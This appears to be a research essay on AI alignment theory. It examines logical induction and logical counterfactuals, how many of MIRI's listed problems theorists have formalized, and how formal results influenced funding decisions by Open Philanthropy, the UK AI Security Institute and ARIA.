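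Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader could be down as much as $4.50 on day 9. By day 100, the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100 and gains another 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If someone has proved that at least one of φ and ψ holds, one share in each is together worth at least $1. Buying one for 20 cents and the other for 30 cents guarantees a profit of at least 50 cents.

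Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable market can meet the criterion. Their algorithm combines more and more of the efficient traders into a single firm, and gives each of them a limited budget and a fixed weight. On day n it looks for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds

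1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

If any trader could exploit the market, the firm would also make unlimited gains, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and can lose at most $2 on all the others. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Suitable prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or more, no price would balance the market. A trader that moves gradually from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

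### Two theorems and the cost in computing time

The limit coherence theorem shows that the price of each sentence settles down, and that the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution over all the ways to complete the axioms. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof, then buy shares and gain 10 cents on each. The limit coherence theorem answers, in nearly the same words, the question that Soares and Fallenstein called "impossible possibilities".

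Provability induction concerns speed. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. We can check any single case by running the program, but if a run on input n takes 2ⁿ days, checking the twentieth case takes more than a million days. For large enough n, a logical inductor will price the nth case close to $1 by day n, long before anyone could finish checking it. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced cases, wait for each proof and collect the difference.

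The theorem doesn't establish when the inductor will start to do this. Suppose we could compute, for every provable sentence and every price below $1, a deadline after which the sentence stays above that price. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. One or the other would eventually turn up, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But logicians have shown that no program can decide provability in general, so no program can compute the deadlines.

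The algorithm also finds each day's prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal" and call the whole account theoretically interesting but impractical. They also call it a partial solution, as does a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). The entry for logical priors has a question mark partly because a bounded reasoner can approximate the limiting prices but can't know how good the approximation is.

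There is still a good case that the formalization is adequate. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from reasoning of this kind, and their algorithm has the first 12. They designed it for only two of those, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. This comes close to passing Wentworth's acid test for a true name. They also reported that the algorithm isn't efficient, can't choose which questions to work on, and lacks one property that is incompatible with some of the others. It is unclear whether the algorithm has the remaining two properties, one of which concerns logical counterfactuals.

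### Logical counterfactuals

An agent that chooses between actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will take only one of them. Taking any other is logically impossible, so assuming that it does leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other earns 0. If we hold the copy's action fixed, defecting always earns more. But the copy must do the same thing as the program, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, and cooperating is better.

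It isn't clear whether this reasoning extends to cases where the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches the first player only 98% of the time. If that 98% rate would hold whichever action the first player took, cooperating would earn 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 on average and defecting would earn 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. But an observed match rate doesn't establish whether it would hold, which is a question that a theory of logical counterfactuals should answer.

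People often handle such questions well. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. Now that the theorem has been proved, logic alone gives no reason to prefer that answer to "1 = 2".

Logical inductors may give sensible answers to counterfactual questions about a theorem before it is proved, because their prices still allow for the theorem to be false. After the proof, sensible answers are not guaranteed. The probability of ψ given φ is P(φ and ψ)/P(φ), and when φ is false and refutable, both prices fall toward zero. If they are 0.0009 and 0.001, the answer is 90%, but an error of 0.0005 in the first price can lower it to 40%. Traders have little reason to correct the error, because once the theorem prover has refuted φ, shares in "φ and ψ" are worthless whether or not ψ was the sensible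 answer. The market works for logical uncertainty because proofs eventually expose bad prices, but there is no comparable check on counterfactuals.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that theorists did not yet understand logical counterfactuals well. *Logical Induction* lists them as an open question, even in its revised version of December 2020. Logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals came from the same research programme and passed the same test of tractability, but the programme succeeded only with logical uncertainty. Anyone who knew the programme only through *Logical Induction* would overestimate how well it had done on its problems.

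### How far to trust the count

MIRI had filtered both lists by its rule of working only on tractable problems. The original version of the first, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, had a section on why its topics were tractable, and for the second, Taylor and colleagues looked for topics that "appear tractable today". The number of problems under each heading also reflects this rule. Soares and Fallenstein called value learning "vital" but listed only three technical problems under it, compared with eight under the design of reliable agents, which they thought raised the "largest number of currently tractable research questions". Both problems that theorists later formalized as posed are among those eight.

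The lists include only problems that looked approachable, so counting against them misses failures on other problems. This bias would make a high success rate unimpressive, but it makes a low one more informative. If theorists have fully formalized few of the problems they expected to make progress on, they probably haven't done better with the ones they left out.

The lists also miss some successes. Neither includes goal-directedness, for which MacDermott and colleagues later proposed a measure. Taylor and colleagues stipulated that a system "has goals" if it optimizes some objective function.

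Coders can also disagree. The theorem on natural latents shows when one kind of shared summary implies another, but it doesn't take a goal and locate its subject in a world model, so a strict coder would say nobody has formalized ontology identification. Resolving all six question marks strictly changes the totals to 1 formalized as posed, 10 in a narrower version and 11 not formalized. The strict and generous codings agree on 16 of the 22 problems, or 73%. Two coders with these totals would agree on about 43% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.73 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.52, which is too low to support fine comparisons.

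Some questions don't fit the coding rule well. Taylor and colleagues often ask how to train a system to do something, which engineers might manage without a definition. For informed oversight, they consider a program that writes novels and might plagiarize. With each novel, it could submit a report listing the works it borrowed from, but they don't know what form a report should take to reveal offences that nobody has thought of. A training method that produced useful reports would be progress, but the rule would still count the problem as not formalized.

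Ten years may also be too short. Suppose, for illustration, that theorists have a 5% chance each year of formalizing a clear concept and never formalize a muddled one. After ten years, 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the clear concepts would still lack a formalization, so an unformalized concept that started with even odds of being clear would still have a 37% chance of being clear. After 40 years without success, the chance would be about 11%. The history of logical uncertainty suggests that such waits are realistic. Someone who listed Good's problem in 1950 and checked it in 1960, or even in 2010, would have missed the 2016 result.

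### How to build a better test

Adding more lists of open problems would help only somewhat, because their compilers also tend to favor problems that already look tractable. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) highlights "tractable and neglected problems", and Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, present four problems "ready for research". Lists from different groups would still reduce the influence of one institute's taste in mathematics.

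A better method would start from the arguments that the concepts are supposed to serve. A researcher could take a set of papers and essays about AI risk from a single year, list every undefined term on which their conclusions depend, and draw a random sample. Terms such as "manipulation" would then be as likely to be selected as terms that suit existing mathematics.

Before looking for any results, the organizers should write down the cases that a definition of each term must get right. For corrigibility, these would include repairing a broken switch and telling selective truths. Two or more people should then search the literature up to a fixed date and code the results independently.

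Researchers counting successes this way should also ask theorists about work they never published. A table of outcomes can't show whether nobody has tried to define a concept or several serious attempts have failed, unless someone also records who tried, for how long and with what tools.

A test that starts now would take at least a decade to give results. Researchers could get an earlier answer by sampling texts from 2014 and searching for definitions published up to 2026. But they already know which concepts have famous definitions, so they should select the terms by a mechanical rule to avoid favouring the ones they remember.

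## How formal results influence funding for alignment theory

According to step 6 of the selection argument, people who count successful formalizations overrate theory agendas. If funders judge agendas this way, formal results should attract more money than they deserve. The best record for checking this comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker that gave MIRI general support four times between 2016 and 2020 and published its reasons.

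### Four grants to MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. To judge the research, it asked MIRI for five of its best recent papers or results. Two technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and eight outside academics divided the same four among themselves. The fifth result, on logical induction, was still confidential, so two people close to Open Philanthropy assessed it after hearing a presentation.

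Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, although the reviewers mostly found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers also generally doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing risks from AI.

MIRI itself chose the five results that Open Philanthropy assessed, though Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, where theorists have had their clearest success, and none concerned corrigibility or human values. This selection should have made MIRI's agenda look stronger than a representative sample would, but Open Philanthropy was still unconvinced.

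The money MIRI did receive was partly a reward for informal work. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support for explaining the value alignment problem, which it had written about in depth as early as 2001. Open Philanthropy also thought its assessment might be wrong, and it wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in the field.

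A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. It attributed the increase largely to two developments. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

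This is the clearest case of a formal result attracting money, but Open Philanthropy drew a modest conclusion from it. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, and had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It did not infer that the other concepts on MIRI's agenda were clear.

Whether one good review should outweigh several lukewarm ones depends on how often reviewers are impressed with and without real progress. Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of reviewers are very impressed by real progress and 2% are very impressed without it. An unimpressed reviewer is then almost no evidence against real progress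 (a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.92), while an enthusiastic one favours it by 5 to 1. But one enthusiast among ten independent reviewers favours it by only about 2.3 to 1. Open Philanthropy told readers that most of its advisers were still doubtful, which let them make this kind of adjustment.

The later grants paid more per year, and Open Philanthropy cited no new formal result for them.

| Award | Amount | Average per year | Main reasons given |
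|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $0.5 million | Early writing on value alignment; doubts about its own assessment |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million | Review of logical induction; less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $1.33 million | A committee's combined judgements |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $3.85 million | A committee's combined judgements |

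The award periods overlap, and with money still to come from the 2019 award, MIRI (2020) expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, or roughly 60% of its budget. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, and it repeated this in 2020. The review of logical induction may therefore have continued to help MIRI. But the award that Open Philanthropy explicitly tied to that review makes up only about a quarter of the $14.6 million total. Support also grew after MIRI decided in 2018 to keep new research private by default, which is hard to explain if Open Philanthropy was basing its grants on the number of theorems MIRI published.

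### Why MIRI turned to policy

When MIRI was recruiting engineers in 2018, it cited its "history of success at deconfusion-style research" as one reason to expect more success. Its examples included logical induction, several theories of decision-making, and early statements of problems such as corrigibility, but it listed no failed attempts.

Two years later Nate Soares, who led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. That push involved building software to test ideas, so its failure is only indirect evidence about the older mathematical agenda. It shows that the list of past successes was a poor guide to how MIRI's next effort would turn out.

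MIRI (2024) then moved policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI systems smarter than humans. Its two main reasons were that it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. Some of its staff had also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed the new order of priorities, though MIRI continued to support some technical research.

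Whatever MIRI thought of alignment theory in 2018, it later judged that the field, including its own work, had made little progress compared with what was needed. This counts against a strong version of step 6, in which formal successes keep theorists and their supporters falsely confident.

Some people thought MIRI had become too pessimistic. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, believed research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience with agent theory to develop frameworks for safety standards. A commenter on the announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the alignment problem, many of them starting from similar assumptions. If they shared a mistake, their failures would be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures. The commenter compared them to the physicists who searched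 for the ether for decades because they took absolute rest for granted. The commenter wanted more money to go to people with their own approaches.

### Where theory stands with funders now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

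UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven research areas. Five are mainly mathematical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. A sixth, on evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, combines mathematical and empirical work. The rest, such as interpretability and AI control, are mostly empirical. The Alignment Project deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, so theory is prominent here partly to correct for neglect elsewhere.

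The Institute grouped its questions by discipline to attract experts from many fields. This brings in new tools, but it also encourages people to look for parts of alignment that suit the tools they already have. In one funded project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to the control of AI systems. That may well be useful, but someone who wants to work out what manipulation is has no obvious discipline to apply under.

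The Institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Feasibility is a sensible criterion, but it adds a second filter to the one researchers apply when they choose a topic. If researchers are five times as likely to propose work on an easy concept as on a hard one, and the funder is three times as likely to accept a proposal on an easy concept, then work on easy concepts is fifteen times as likely to be funded.

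There is also a good argument for funding work that yields theorems. UK AISI quotes Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the project, as saying that provable guarantees suit problems whose solutions must withstand optimization pressure. Wentworth wants true names for a similar reason. This argument supports favouring theorems about adequate definitions, but reviewers can't tell from the proofs alone whether the definitions are adequate.

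Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Only two are clearly theoretical: estimating how often a model will misbehave in ways too rare to find by sampling, and studying mathematically what kinds of solution training tends to produce. A third area, conceptual clarity about risks from AI, covers informal arguments and research on the nature of agency.

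Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, marked eight of the 21 research areas as favourites, including the estimation of rare misbehaviour. That problem already has an exact statement, which is to find the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when its inputs come from a formally specified distribution. By contrast, the funder set a high bar for three areas, including conceptual clarity, and encouraged applicants to choose something else if they could. It explained that agency research had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and added that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

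The funder gave the same two reasons for discouraging work on more transparent designs for language models, which is largely engineering, so it was wary of intractable work in general. It also asked theorists to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic settings and to check their claims against real neural networks. This helps protect against substitution, but it favours concepts that already have a measurable counterpart in current systems.

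The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, has moved money toward mathematics for a different reason. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme originally set aside £18 million to develop specialized AI systems that would work with its mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency decided to put more into the tools themselves because general AI systems had improved faster than expected. Nora Ammann confirms in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to tooling, which is now fully funded. The programme ends in late 2027.

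The tooling ARIA funds covers theory, software for storing and checking proofs, ways for people to review them, and research on governance. The theorists are developing a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and neural networks. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers can often state exactly what a program must never do. Ammann expects that people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the search for proofs. ARIA also funds work on this checking, but it isn't trying to define corrigibility or manipulation.

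### How much of the money goes to theory

None of these funders reports its funding for theory separately, so any estimate is crude. Dividing the Alignment Project's £27 million equally among its eleven areas would put about £12 million into the five mathematical ones. Dividing the $40 million call equally among its 21 areas would put about $4 million into the two theoretical ones, or about $6 million if conceptual clarity is counted as a third. At $1.30 to the pound, the two programmes together would give theory roughly $20 million.

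The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives rough 2025 figures for eleven funders, totaling about $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving provided $400 million. If we add the Alignment Project, which the list leaves out, the $20 million for theory is about 3.5% of the total. The true share could easily be twice as high, since other grants also pay for theory, or it could be lower, since equal division ignores the funders' preferences. Theory's share of research money would be higher, because the total also includes policy work and other spending besides research.

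ARIA's programme is harder to count as theory funding, because much of it supports software and applications. ARIA (2024) put £3.5 million into its first call for mathematical tools, about 6% of the programme's £59 million. The £18 million it moved later is about 31%, but theorists share that money with software developers and governance researchers.

### Whether results attract money or shape the theory

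These records contain little evidence that formal results attract large sums to theory. Logical induction helped MIRI get funding in 2017, but the funder remained sceptical, and the larger award in 2020 had no comparable justification. Theory seems to receive a small share of the money today. ARIA invested more in mathematics because AI progress had changed its view of what was worth building, and it cited no breakthrough in alignment theory.

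There is better evidence that funders favour the parts of theory where progress is easy to recognize. The 2025 call named a precisely stated problem as a favourite and set a high bar for research on agency. The Alignment Project scored proposals for feasibility. As early as 2016, Open Philanthropy told MIRI that renewal after two years would probably require a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for its research, or impressive results elsewhere. Researchers who depend on such funders have good reason to choose topics that yield theorems. Wentworth describes a similar incentive in his hypothetical, where funders keep paying Bob for tangible results.

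Funders probably favour tractable concepts within alignment theory, though they don't appear to overrate theory as a whole and may even underrate it. The main counterexample to this preference for tractable concepts is the 2020 grant to MIRI, which supported research that few outsiders could see. The evidence is limited to a handful of cases, most of them involving one funder, whose published reasons may not be complete.

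### A funder's comparison

Suppose a funder is choosing between two agendas. Agenda A has six results, all on targets its researchers chose as they went along. Agenda B's researchers named five targets in advance and reached two. Agenda A looks more productive.

If a good research method reaches half of its targets and a poor one reaches a tenth, the probability of reaching exactly two of five is 10 × 0.5² × 0.5³ ≈ 0.313 with a good method and 10 × 0.1² × 0.9³ ≈ 0.073 with a poor one. B's record is therefore about 4.3 times as likely with a good method, which raises the probability that B's method is good from 50% to 81%.

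A's record can't be assessed without knowing how many attempts its researchers made.

| Attempts behind A's results | Chance of six or more with a good method | Chance with a poor method | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.0005 | About 1,100 |
| 50 | Almost 1 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 100 | Almost 1 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

A's six results would give it a far better record than B if they came from 12 attempts, but they would be almost no evidence if they came from 100. A small group could not once have made a hundred serious attempts, but AI systems that search for proofs cheaply make such numbers realistic. A's researchers may also have chosen each target only after seeing how to reach it, in which case the funder could learn little from the results even if there were only 12 attempts.

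B took a risk by naming its targets. Reaching only one of the five would have favoured a poor method by about 2 to 1, and reaching none by 19 to 1. The funder also has to judge how hard the targets were. If they were so easy that a good method would reach 90% of them and a poor one 40%, reaching two of the five would favour a poor method by more than 40 to 1.

The funder might still reasonably choose A. Research can be worth funding for one very valuable result, no matter how many failures came before it. Open Philanthropy reasoned somewhat like this in 2017, when it paid for a chance of extremely valuable research without expecting most of the agenda to work. The comparison is most useful to a funder who wants to know what the next five years of an agenda will produce.

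### What funders could ask for

Naming targets in advance is the easiest change, since applicants already write plans. The main drawback is that researchers often discover the right question while working on the wrong one. Soares, for example, was mainly working on the newer research when he found a solution to the original version of a problem on MIRI's 2014 agenda, about agents that build successors. A funder could let researchers change targets at any time, as long as they record the date and the reason and keep the old target in the count. Someone other than the applicants should rate how hard the targets are, or applicants will learn to promise easy ones.

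Some concepts aren't yet clear enough for a funder to name as targets. Coefficient Giving expected to consider planning grants of three or six months in its area for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, so that applicants could develop a full proposal. Funders could offer similar grants for concepts that nobody knows how to formalize, and accept a clear explanation of the difficulty as the result. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, its smallest grants were £50,000. Five per cent of its £27 million would pay for 27 grants of that size. Many would produce no progress, and the funder would have trouble telling whether the work had been done carefully.

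Publishing failures would supply the missing number in A's record. Researchers will do this only if they don't lose their next grant over a failed attempt, so funders have to reward good reports of failures. Writing these reports takes time away from research. Some researchers also worry that their ideas could be dangerous, and MIRI tried to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. MIRI was unusually frank in admitting that the 2017 push had largely failed, but it had kept the technical details private, so other researchers could learn little from the admission. Sharing a confidential record of attempts with funders would avoid part of this problem.

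Of the remedies, testing whether definitions are adequate takes the most work. For example, in the 2016 review that preceded a $500,000 grant, one Open Philanthropy officer spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda. The process also required the work of the reviewers, a day-long meeting and considerable time from MIRI's senior staff. Even then, the reviews mainly concerned the quality and relevance of the work. Qualified reviewers were hard to find, so one paper had only one outside reviewer.

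Paying people to break a definition may be more efficient than asking their opinion of it. In its cybersecurity work, ARIA funds teams to build software with machine-checked security proofs, and has a separate team attack each finished system. The proof shows that the software meets its specification, but the attackers may find something the specification missed. Funders of alignment theory could similarly offer prizes for counterexamples to a proposed definition. MIRI told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions. A small fraction of that could have paid for many attempts to find flaws like the one in Harms's measure of corrigibility.

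Prizes would work less well for manipulation than for software security, because everyone can agree that a defence failed when an attacker breaks into a computer, but people may disagree about whether a piece of persuasion is manipulative. The organizers would first have to write down some agreed cases and appoint judges for the rest. If the judges kept disagreeing about ordinary examples, the funder would learn that the informal concept was unclear before paying anyone to prove theorems about it.
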